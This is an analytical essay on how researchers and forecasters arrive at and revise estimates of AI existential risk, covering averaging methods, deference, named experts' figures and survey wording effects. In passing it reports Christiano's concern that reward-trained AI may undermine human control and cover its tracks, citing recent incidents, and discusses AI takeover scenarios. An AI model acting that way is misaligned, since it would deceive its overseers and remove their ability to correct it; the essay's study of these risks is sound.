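In 2025 Robins turned the estimate from his own reasoning into an all-things-considered one using three "Bayes factors", which are meant to measure how strongly a piece of evidence counts for or against doom. He used 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed calm. Together they cut his estimate to 9 percent of its original value.

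In 2026 he dropped the factors for history and for insiders, and gave the superforecasters 60 percent of the weight in a plain average:

0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42 percent

The 0.88 percent is the superforecasters' median in a May and June 2026 survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

At least 12 points of the 14-point rise came from the change in method, and Robins himself says that the method accounts for most of the increase. Putting his old 37.5 percent through the new formula gives 15.5 percent, so the changed probabilities that reflect his new view of AI account for about 2 points. Putting his new 42.22 percent through the old factors gives 3.8 percent, in which case the changed probabilities account for less than half a point.

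Part of this change happened in 2025, when Shapira persuaded Robins during the debate to weaken the three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and Robins announced a new p(doom) of 8 percent. In his 2026 post, Robins nevertheless measures the rise from 3.38 percent.

The old method also misapplied Bayes factors. Robins multiplied the probability by them, but they should multiply the odds, as Shapira pointed out in the debate. Applied correctly, the same factors reduce 37.5 percent to about 5.1 percent. A forum reader named Jason noticed that the old method could not give an answer above 9 percent, even if Robins's own reasoning had made doom certain. The new formula also has a cap, at about 40 percent.

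Jason also guessed that Robins might have picked different factors if his analysis had produced a different number. Before he started, Robins believed the answer was between 1 and 5 percent, and 2.76 percent is near the middle of that range. He told Shapira that the factors had been behind his intuition all along. That is possible, but someone who chooses the last factor after seeing the running total can get almost any number.

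His reasons for dropping two of the factors are uneven. He now thinks humanity's survival so far tells us little, since nobody would be around to record an earlier extinction. But his 2025 list of failed prophecies included overpopulation and worldwide totalitarianism, and people would have survived those to record them. The other factor was insiders' calm. He had argued that company heads and presidents would "pull the plug" if they expected AI to kill their children. A reader who works in government told him that he greatly overestimated what top officials know and should discount this entirely. By 2026 Robins agreed, and thought developers might see the danger and carry on because they felt trapped in a race. He also mentions that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had since signed a statement calling for government action on loss-of-control risks. By the reasoning he had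 used before, their alarm should have been a reason to raise his estimate. Removing the factor makes sense only if insiders' opinions are no evidence either way.

### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

Robins calls the 60 percent weight "largely arbitrary" and mentions that he could have adjusted on a logarithmic scale. That means averaging the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to the geometric mean that Bates used, with unequal weights. His 42.22 percent is odds of 1 to 1.37, and the superforecasters' 0.88 percent is odds of about 1 to 113. With the same weights as before,

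1.37^0.4 × 113^0.6 ≈ 19.3

which means odds of 1 to 19.3, or a p(doom) of 4.9 percent. The choice between two respectable ways of averaging therefore changes the answer by a factor of three and a half.

As in Bates's case, the plain average suits someone who is unsure which of two analyses is right, while averaging log odds suits someone pooling separate forecasts. Small numbers affect the two methods very differently. If the superforecasters had said 0.01 percent, the plain average would have fallen only from 17.4 to 16.9 percent, while the log-odds average would have fallen from 4.9 to 0.35 percent. Neither result seems quite right. The answer should depend on whether the people one trusts say 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but few people can distinguish such small probabilities well enough to justify a fourteenfold change.

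The same choice affects how to interpret Hinton's estimate. Averaging his own 50 percent equally with other people's 5 percent in log odds gives about 19 percent, which is inside his range. He may have given his own view much more weight than the plain average suggested.

The two inputs probably describe different events, though both calculations treat them as the same. The superforecasters gave a 0.88 percent chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins's definition of doom can include a permanent dictatorship, and his worksheet counts every future in which superintelligence arrives and peace doesn't follow, though some of those futures need not involve any deaths. Conversely, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count for the superforecasters even if everyone else recovered. The deadline also matters, because using the superforecasters'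 median for 2100, 2.4 percent, would raise the plain average only to 18.3 percent but the log-odds average to 8.7 percent.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who took part in an earlier study of the same question, raised a similar problem in a comment on Robins's 2025 post. He put his own p(doom) at 20 to 30 percent but the chance of literal extinction below 5 percent. Someone like him could agree with the superforecasters about deaths and still give a p(doom) much higher than their figure. The superforecasters Robins deferred to might have given a higher number if they had answered his question.

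### Other people's estimates as evidence

Philosophers who study disagreement often use the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide the bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. David Christensen, who made the example well known, thinks each should now be about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. Feeling sure of one's own answer is no reason to favor it, because the friend feels just as sure. Researchers who disagree about AI are in the same position, except that they can't settle the disagreement with a calculator.

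Robins gave Shapira a blunter example, saying that someone who is 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous should become much less sure on learning what the experts think. Shapira answered that vaccine experts agree about how vaccines work, whereas his podcast guests who don't expect doom give incompatible reasons.

This objection is stronger than it may sound. Suppose three skeptics each rely on a different safeguard: AI will arrive late, it will be friendly by default, or researchers will learn to control it. Each skeptic gives their own safeguard a 98 percent chance of holding and each of the others 10 percent. All three would therefore put the probability of doom at 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 1.6 percent, and so would someone who deferred to their conclusions. But averaging their estimates for each safeguard gives every safeguard a 39 percent chance of holding, and the chance that all three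 fail is then 22 percent. (Both calculations treat the safeguards as independent.) Robins said he would trust the superforecasters less if they turned out to be divided in this way.

A comment under *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* makes the usual argument that we should partly defer to superforecasters about the end of the world because they have beaten supposed experts at predicting other things. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on 38 short-run questions. That result is a reason to listen to both groups rather than only to the superforecasters.

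In 2025 Robins relied on a superforecaster figure of 0.12 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, this figure came from a group chosen for its skepticism, while a concerned group of domain experts in the same study said 20 percent. If Robins gave the concerned group's figure 60 percent of the weight today, his all-things-considered estimate would be 29 percent instead of 17. Choosing whom to trust therefore requires some of the judgment about AI that deference was supposed to replace. Similarly, the philosopher Adam Elga argued that people who disagree about abortion also disagree about many connected questions, so each side has grounds for doubting that the other is equally reliable.

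Hinton has better grounds than most people for ignoring a majority. In a December 2024 interview on the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* page, he recalls that everybody else thought his subject was "a ridiculous thing to study" and says he got used to being the only one in the room who was right. If he had adopted his colleagues' opinion of neural networks, he might have worked on something else. Still, many lone dissenters turn out to be wrong, and they get less attention than the ones who win Nobel Prizes. People can also defer to the majority about a probability without acting like the majority. A scientist can agree that a project will probably fail and still work on it because the payoff would be large.

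### Counting the same opinion twice

Deferring to other people's estimates can make sense for an individual but leave everyone else with less information. Suppose one researcher independently arrives at 60 percent and four colleagues each arrive at 5 percent. The average is 16 percent, so she announces 16. A journalist then averages the five published figures and gets 7.2 percent. This counts the colleagues' views twice, once inside her number and once as their own, and her original estimate loses most of its weight. Averaging Hinton's 10 to 20 percent with the estimates of people he had already taken into account makes the same mistake.

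If the four colleagues also defer, all five announce 16 percent. The average is now correct, but the agreement is misleading because outsiders can't see that one of the five experts had reached 60. Newcomers may then adopt 16 percent because others hold it, without working through the arguments. This is called herding, and each person who does it makes the figure look better supported, which leads more people to copy it.

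The influence can also be circular. Robins's 2026 post cites warnings from Nobel-winning professors as a reason to take doom seriously, and Hinton, a Nobel laureate, bases his public figure on the opinions of people he knows. Hinton will have influenced some of those people. Nobody can tell from published figures how common this is, because most people who state a p(doom) don't say whether they have already adjusted it for other people's views. Because Hinton gave both figures, someone pooling estimates could use his unadjusted "more than 50%" and leave out his adjusted 10 to 20 percent.

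## Named researchers' estimates over the years

Robins published two versions of his worksheet a year apart, so anyone can see which inputs he changed. Better-known researchers mostly state their estimates in interviews, posts and lectures, and may give a probability of extinction one year and of loss of control the next. The table covers ten of them, and its last column shows whether a later statement revises the earlier estimate, repeats it, or answers a different question. A dash means that the speaker gave no deadline or condition, or that there is no earlier statement to compare.

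| Person | Date | Outcome | Probability | Deadline or condition | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 | 100 years | – |
| Toby Ord | 2024 | Same | Hasn't "moved that far" | Same | None |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% | – | – |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 46% | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Different question |
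| Paul Christiano | 9 September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 4%; 15% | 1 year; 3 years | Real revision, with new deadlines |
| Paul Christiano | 9 November 2026 | AI takeover | "High"; "something like a coin flip" | 3 years; the coin flip assumes the fastest possible development | New condition |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life, by death, enslavement or collateral damage | "Maybe 20 percent" | 1 year | New outcome |
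| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | 1 year | Possibly none |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | AI turns out catastrophic | About 20% | – | – |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | 10–25% | – | – |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | – | New wording |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Existential threat | More than 50%; 10–20% after weighing others' views | – | – |
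| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | "Doom" | 10–20% | – | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2025 | Extinction | Above 90% (his institute's leadership) | No aggressive policy response soon | None visible |
| Yann LeCun | 2026 | "Doom" | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | – | New comparison |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | 10 years | – |
| Alex Turner | 14 September 2026 | AI takeover | About 1 in 3 | – | – |
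| Alex Turner | 23 October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 1 in 3 | 10 years | New outcome and deadline |
| Geoffrey Irving | 3 October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | – | – |

Only Christiano's rows show a real revision that one can put a number on, and even that takes some arithmetic.

### Paul Christiano in 2023 and 2026

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and in April 2023 he answered several versions of the question in a post called *My views on "doom"*. He gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete,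 and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period. The last number is much higher because it includes futures that people ruin without any AI taking charge.

Christiano also warned that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. In odds, 33 percent is 1 to 2 and 66 percent is about 2 to 1, so his answers could vary by a factor of four. We can't infer much from a later change in his estimate unless it is larger than that.

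Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He called these all-things-considered estimates that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and said he had no model behind them that would give precise or stable numbers.

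Christiano's new estimate of 15 percent covers only three years, so it isn't directly comparable with his 22 percent from 2023. The summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, an interview from 2023, gives his forecasts for very powerful AI as 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. If a takeover requires AI of that kind, and early systems are no more dangerous than later ones, his 2023 views imply about a 3 percent chance (0.15 × 0.22) of a takeover by 2030. His new figure for nearly the same period is 15 percent, so the odds he gives have risen about fivefold.

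That is a real revision, though not much bigger than the variation he had warned about. It may also be almost entirely about timing, because someone who still put the overall chance of takeover at 22 percent could assign 15 of those percentage points to the next three years.

His later statements suggest that the overall figure has risen too. On 9 November, opening a lecture series that Hinton hosts in Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it.

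He found it hard to say what "high" meant. If development goes as fast as possible, he said, the chance is "something like a coin flip". His 2023 estimate of 22 percent made no such assumption about speed, so the two estimates can't be compared directly. If he thought full-speed development was about 44 percent likely and saw no danger otherwise, his overall estimate could still be 22 percent. But he also told the audience that the risk stays "exceptionally high" even if governments sharply slow development, which is hard to reconcile with his 2023 estimate.

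His one-year figures are harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him from a podcast a week later as saying that the risk over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline treats this as an estimate of 10 percent, more than double the 4 percent he had given in September. But in ratio terms, 4 percent is also closer to 10 than to 1, since it is four times 1 and 10 is only two and a half times 4. Christiano may therefore not have changed his mind in those two months. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes a figure of "maybe 20 percent" from the lectures, but this doesn't settle the question because it also includes people whose lives AI disrupts as collateral damage.

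At least some of his November figures fit together. On the same podcast, according to the summary by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control it. One third times one half is 17 percent, and he told Patel that the risk in a reckless race was "significantly more than" 10 percent. (Several approaches used together might do better than any one of them.)

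He is more alarmed now mostly because he expects powerful AI sooner. In 2023 he put the probability of very powerful AI by 2030 at 15 percent, and in 2026 he put the probability of superintelligence within a year at 30 percent. In his September statement, he cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He thinks full automation could take from several months to several years. If each generation of automated researchers then improves the next, he expects six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade has. By November he was also citing hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

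Incidents also influenced Christiano's estimate. He had long thought it possible in theory that training an AI to get as much reward as it can would lead it to undermine human control and cover its tracks. He now writes that recent incidents make this more than a theoretical possibility. In Toronto he discussed one of them, a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's systems. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him saying that the last three to six months had looked roughly like what one would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen". In terms of the odds formula, he thinks these events were much more likely in a world heading for a takeover. He gives no new argument as a reason for the change.

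### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Neither Hinton nor Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, was known for a p(doom) before 2023, so nobody can calculate the size of their famous change of mind that year. The best measure is how they changed their predictions of when AI would match or surpass people. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023, as he left Google, that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. That week he shortened this to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Bengio told a US Senate committee in July that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that he now believed it could come within a few years or decades.

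A new capability and an argument together made Hinton worry. Google's language models had started to explain why jokes were funny, which he had regarded as a test of real understanding. After years of trying to make computers learn more like brains, he had also come to suspect that the computers' own way was better. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then share it all by copying numbers, while people pass on what they know slowly, by talking. The facts behind this argument had been available for years, but it began to worry him once the models were good enough that their way of learning looked like a serious rival to ours.

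Bengio had also long known the arguments about dangerous AI, but until ChatGPT appeared he thought they concerned a distant future. In August 2023 he wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work could be harmful, and suggested that this had kept him from thinking the problem through earlier.

Other people's alarm probably had some influence on Bengio and Hinton. Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development in March 2023, Hinton spoke out in May, and both then signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. But the reasons they gave were about the AI systems themselves. We have less evidence that their views on controlling AI changed. Someone who had always thought superintelligence would be very hard to control, but didn't expect it until 2070, could have become frightened in 2023 just by coming to expect it sooner.

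### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 researchers at Anthropic began telling the public that AI might kill everyone. Scribner reports that one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the company and wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Hubinger, who heads alignment science there, backed him up: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The next day, Christiano published his statement on joining OpenAI's board. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported it as support for the Anthropic researchers' warning and mentioned an influential 2016 paper on AI safety that Christiano wrote with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

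Within days, Hubinger's ten-year estimate was being reported with a 2030 deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his words in full and a few lines later describes them as a greater than 10 percent chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The date may have come from coverage of Coxon, since Forlini (2026) attributed it to Coxon in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept Hubinger's ten years. If the danger were the same every year, 10 percent over a decade would mean about 4 percent by the end of 2030, so Shendruk's version more than doubles the risk Hubinger described. If Hubinger repeated his estimate next year and was quoted correctly, a reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that he had become less worried.

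The same thing happened to Christiano's lectures. He told the audience that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. In the line above Wells's article, this became "AI will probably kill most of us". But a cause of death can be the most likely one without being more likely than not. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for only about a quarter of deaths, so an AI accident could be the most likely cause at something like 30 percent. Wilkins opens by applying the coin flip to the next year or so, though Christiano had given it for three years and only for the fastest possible development.

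It isn't clear that Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, has greatly revised his estimate. In March 2024 he published a post called *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, and by October 2026 he was giving a 1 in 3 chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. But in the 2024 post he criticized particular arguments and gave no low probability to compare with the later one. He could have rejected those arguments and still thought the outcome fairly likely.

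EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports Turner's October estimate of about 1 in 3. Six weeks earlier, in a newspaper essay on 14 September, he had given roughly the same odds of an AI *takeover*, a much broader outcome, with no deadline. If both figures were precise, he must have become more worried in between, or else believe that nearly every takeover comes soon and kills everyone. But he called the October number an intuitive judgment based on his experience, so he is probably using "one in three" to express how worried he is in general, much as Hinton seems to use 10 to 20 percent. In explaining his worry, he cited the difficulty of predicting what large training runs will produce. He had left Google over a contract with the Pentagon, which doesn't obviously bear on the risk of extinction.

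Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave a higher estimate of about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Within about seven weeks, three safety researchers who had seen the same summer's news had put the chance of everyone dying at more than 10 percent, 33 percent and about 50 percent.

So many warnings came in so short a time that the people giving them may have influenced one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that recent events had already led him to expect drastic change within months rather than years, and that Christiano's podcast interview pushed him further that way, partly because of Christiano's standing in the field. It is reasonable for Häggström to give weight to Christiano's view, but his alarm then adds little to what a reader already knows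 from Christiano's. Christiano's September figures were all-things-considered estimates, so they may already include some of what his colleagues think.

### Estimates that stayed put

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10. When people asked him for new numbers four years later, he answered that his estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. Anything between about 3 and 32 percent rounds to 1 in 10 this way, so Ord's estimate could have risen from 5 to 25 percent, a sixfold increase in the odds, without changing the figure he reported.

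Ord's total stayed stable even though some developments raised the risk in his view and others lowered it. When he wrote the book, the most advanced systems were game-playing programs that were built to win and had no information about human values. Language models replaced them. These were not inherently agents, and they had been trained on an enormous amount of text about how people judge one another, so Ord thought the remaining difficulty was getting AI to care about human values. He saw this as good news, along with the new interest from governments, but the largest companies on Earth had also begun racing each other. He called the overall picture for AI mixed. Since then, developers have turned language models into agents, which takes away part of the good news.

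Hinton's public estimate has barely changed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. At a constant yearly risk, that is about 15 percent over 30 years, the middle of the 10 to 20 percent range he gave for that period in December 2024. The 10 to 20 percent estimate may be higher only because it covers a longer period.

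Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization might be 10 to 25 percent, counting both misuse and AI going wrong by itself. In September 2025 he told an Axios event that there was a 25 percent chance of things going really badly, which could be a rise or just the top of his earlier range. A year later Scribner and Shendruk both still gave 10 to 25 percent. Amodei (2026) writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but also that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate likelihood. A danger can get closer in time without becoming more probable overall.

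LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is at the other end of the scale. Lists of p(doom)s usually put him below 0.01 percent because he once compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out. Scribner quotes him more recently as calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A nuclear war is far more likely than a giant asteroid strike, so the newer remark is compatible with a much higher estimate, but he may simply have chosen a different comparison. He too says that any such guess is a wild one.

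Shendruk lists Yudkowsky at above 95 percent. *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, puts the estimate of his institute's leaders at "upward of 90%", but only if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The two figures could express the same view, or the first could mean that he doesn't expect governments to respond that way. His one great change of mind came much earlier. Around 2000 he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, because he expected anything intelligent enough to work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had decided that this was a mistake. No AI of the time could have given him evidence of that, so his reversal is the clearest one here to have come from argument alone.

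Clear downward revisions are much harder to find. Bengio comes closest. In January 2026 he told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic, because work at LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded, convinced him that it was possible to build AI without hidden goals. He didn't give a new probability. Hinton also found a reason for hope in August 2025, when he suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, but a year later his estimate was still 10 to 20 percent.

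Researchers who lowered their estimates may seem rare partly because they get less coverage. A scientist who becomes frightened may resign, write an essay and appear on television, while one who becomes less frightened will more likely go back to other work, and few journalists will ask why. But the evidence from 2026 mostly pointed toward faster progress and worse behavior by AI agents, so we should expect more people to have raised their estimates than lowered them that year.

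### Timothy Gowers begins to form a view

Most public estimates come from people who settled on one long ago, and how they first came to consider the question usually goes unrecorded. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, explains how he came to think seriously about the question after avoiding it.

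Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, prompted Gowers to look into AI risk. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He then invited Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers had until then worried more about climate change. He accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be about AI and decided it was time to find out.

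He admits that part of him had been "actively resisting". He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He compares this to his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He never read it and kept eating meat.

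This kind of reluctance can keep a person's estimate low without any argument for it, because the person never looks at the evidence. Bengio's account of his own delay is similar. Avoidance could also keep an estimate high, for instance in someone who has given up a career over AI risk and would rather not read a good case that the danger is small.

Gowers also describes how shallow his earlier opinion was. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he relied mainly on the argument that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now sorts arguments into layers, with the objections that first occur to people at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and then the replies to those. His own objections all came from the bottom layer. They may still be right, but he didn't know that replies to them existed.

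Tsimerman's decision, the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident, and a book by Soares and Yudkowsky changed his attitude within a few months. A colleague had handed him the book at a conference dinner, and he read it in 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected. Other people's alarm came first, and its main effect was to make him willing to look at the evidence himself rather than just copy their estimates. He warns readers that he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

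### Who gets asked, and who can afford to change

Famous people's statements are a poor sample of what researchers think. Journalists look for people with striking views, so they have little reason to quote someone whose p(doom) has been 3 percent for years. Most of the people in the table also became known partly for their opinions on this subject, so those opinions are probably not typical.

People who state a number in public also have a reason to keep it. Interviewers have asked Hinton the same question for years, and he can answer "10 to 20 percent" without thinking it through again. If he said 40 percent next month, he would have to explain the change, and critics would call it hype or panic. A wide range makes it easier to stay consistent. Hinton could have moved from 10 to 20 percent, which more than doubles the odds, and Amodei from 10 to 25 percent, which triples them, without either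 of them changing his public answer.

Estimates given as lower bounds are even less likely to need revision. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" would remain true if his real estimate rose to 90 percent. Shendruk's list has Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at "more than 0 percent", which would remain true unless his estimate fell to zero. Lower bounds give some indication of how worried the speaker is willing to sound, but they are nearly useless for measuring change.

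Employers and audiences also affect the estimates people give, though it is hard to say in which direction. Shendruk suspects that people in the industry benefit from talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts from the harm AI already does. Wilkins thinks Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warning, since someone who believed it would surely be trying to shut the company down. Christiano answers that the board can reduce the risk, and he stressed on the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen. A board member or employee might exaggerate to attract attention, or hold back to keep a job. Turner and Coxon had left their companies, which gave them more freedom to speak, but people who resign over AI are not a typical group either.

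## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Surveys can reach thousands of researchers whom journalists have never contacted. The longest-running one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known result is a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad.

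### Four versions of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them all $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) responded. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only two conferences and had 352 and 738 respondents, respectively.

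Nearly every respondent estimated the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example. For this question they had to assume that someone eventually builds machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction at random.

| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Answers in 2023 |
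|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, assuming machines that beat human workers at every task | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

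In 2016 only the first question was on the list, and the median was 5 percent then too.

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, Grace warns that describing the results as a risk of extinction can be misleading. Several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5 percent.

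The third outcome in the table, loss of control, can't be more likely than the second, because it is one way for the second to happen. If humans fail to control advanced AI and it wipes them out, then advances in AI have caused their extinction. Yet the people asked about the third outcome gave a median twice as high and a mean about 3 points higher than those asked about the second. In samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap between the means less than one time in a hundred. This looks like the unpacking effect, since "inability to control" describes how the disaster happens, and people who read only "AI advances" have to think of a way themselves.

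Adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference. The median stayed at 5 percent, and the mean was only 1.8 points lower. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

### Why the mean is three times the median

In 2023 the plain extinction question had a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so the upper half of respondents must have given an average of at least 27 percent. Everyone in the lower half answered 5 percent or less, which adds at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the upper half must account for at least the other 13.7 points.

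It is inaccurate to say that "AI researchers think there is a 5 percent chance", because most of them gave a different figure. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, depending on the wording of the question. The median is the better summary of what a typical researcher believes. But a government that regarded all these researchers as equally likely to be right would have reason to use the mean, because the median is the same whether the more worried half say 10 percent or 90.

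### Round numbers

The published statistics suggest that most people answered in round numbers. Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the answers. It was 19 percentage points for the plain extinction question and 29 for the loss-of-control question, in both 2022 and 2023. The obvious way to get these ranges is from quartiles of 1 and 20 percent for the first question and 1 and 30 percent for the second. If people had given finely judged answers such as 7 or 13 percent, two different samples would probably not have matched so exactly on both questions.

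When many people give the same round number, the median can stay the same while opinions change. Suppose 40 percent of researchers say less than 5 percent, 20 percent say exactly 5, and 40 percent say more. Then 9 percent of the researchers could change their answer from 1 percent to 20 percent, and the median would still be 5 percent. The mean would rise by 1.7 percentage points.

The mean answer to the plain extinction question rose from 15.7 percent in 2022 to 16.2 percent in 2023. But only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4.

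### The technology moved and the median did not

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. Researchers did change their forecasts of AI progress. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would be able to beat humans at every task by 2060. A year later that date had moved to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six.

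Researchers' median estimates of the danger stayed the same on the three questions asked in both years, while the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent. The share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. The four conferences and journals added in 2023 probably don't explain this, since respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. Judging by their answers about "extremely bad" outcomes, researchers became less worried in the year AI impressed them most, although the mean for the plain extinction question didn't fall.

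Expecting powerful AI sooner doesn't have to change someone's answer to a question without a deadline. Someone who changed only their expected dates, as Christiano may largely have done, could have given AI Impacts the same probability in both years. Answers to a question that assumes someone builds the machines also don't show whether people expect them in 2047 or 2060.

Some other medians have been just as stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines that beat humans at everything, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. Each survey went to people who had recently published, so these figures don't show whether individual researchers kept the same opinions. Some may have become more worried while others became less so, or newcomers may have brought different views.

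Researchers may have grown more concerned since then. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differ, and people can want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

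### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how question wording affected the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The participants were college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5 percent, or 1 in 20. In the other version, according to AI Impacts, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

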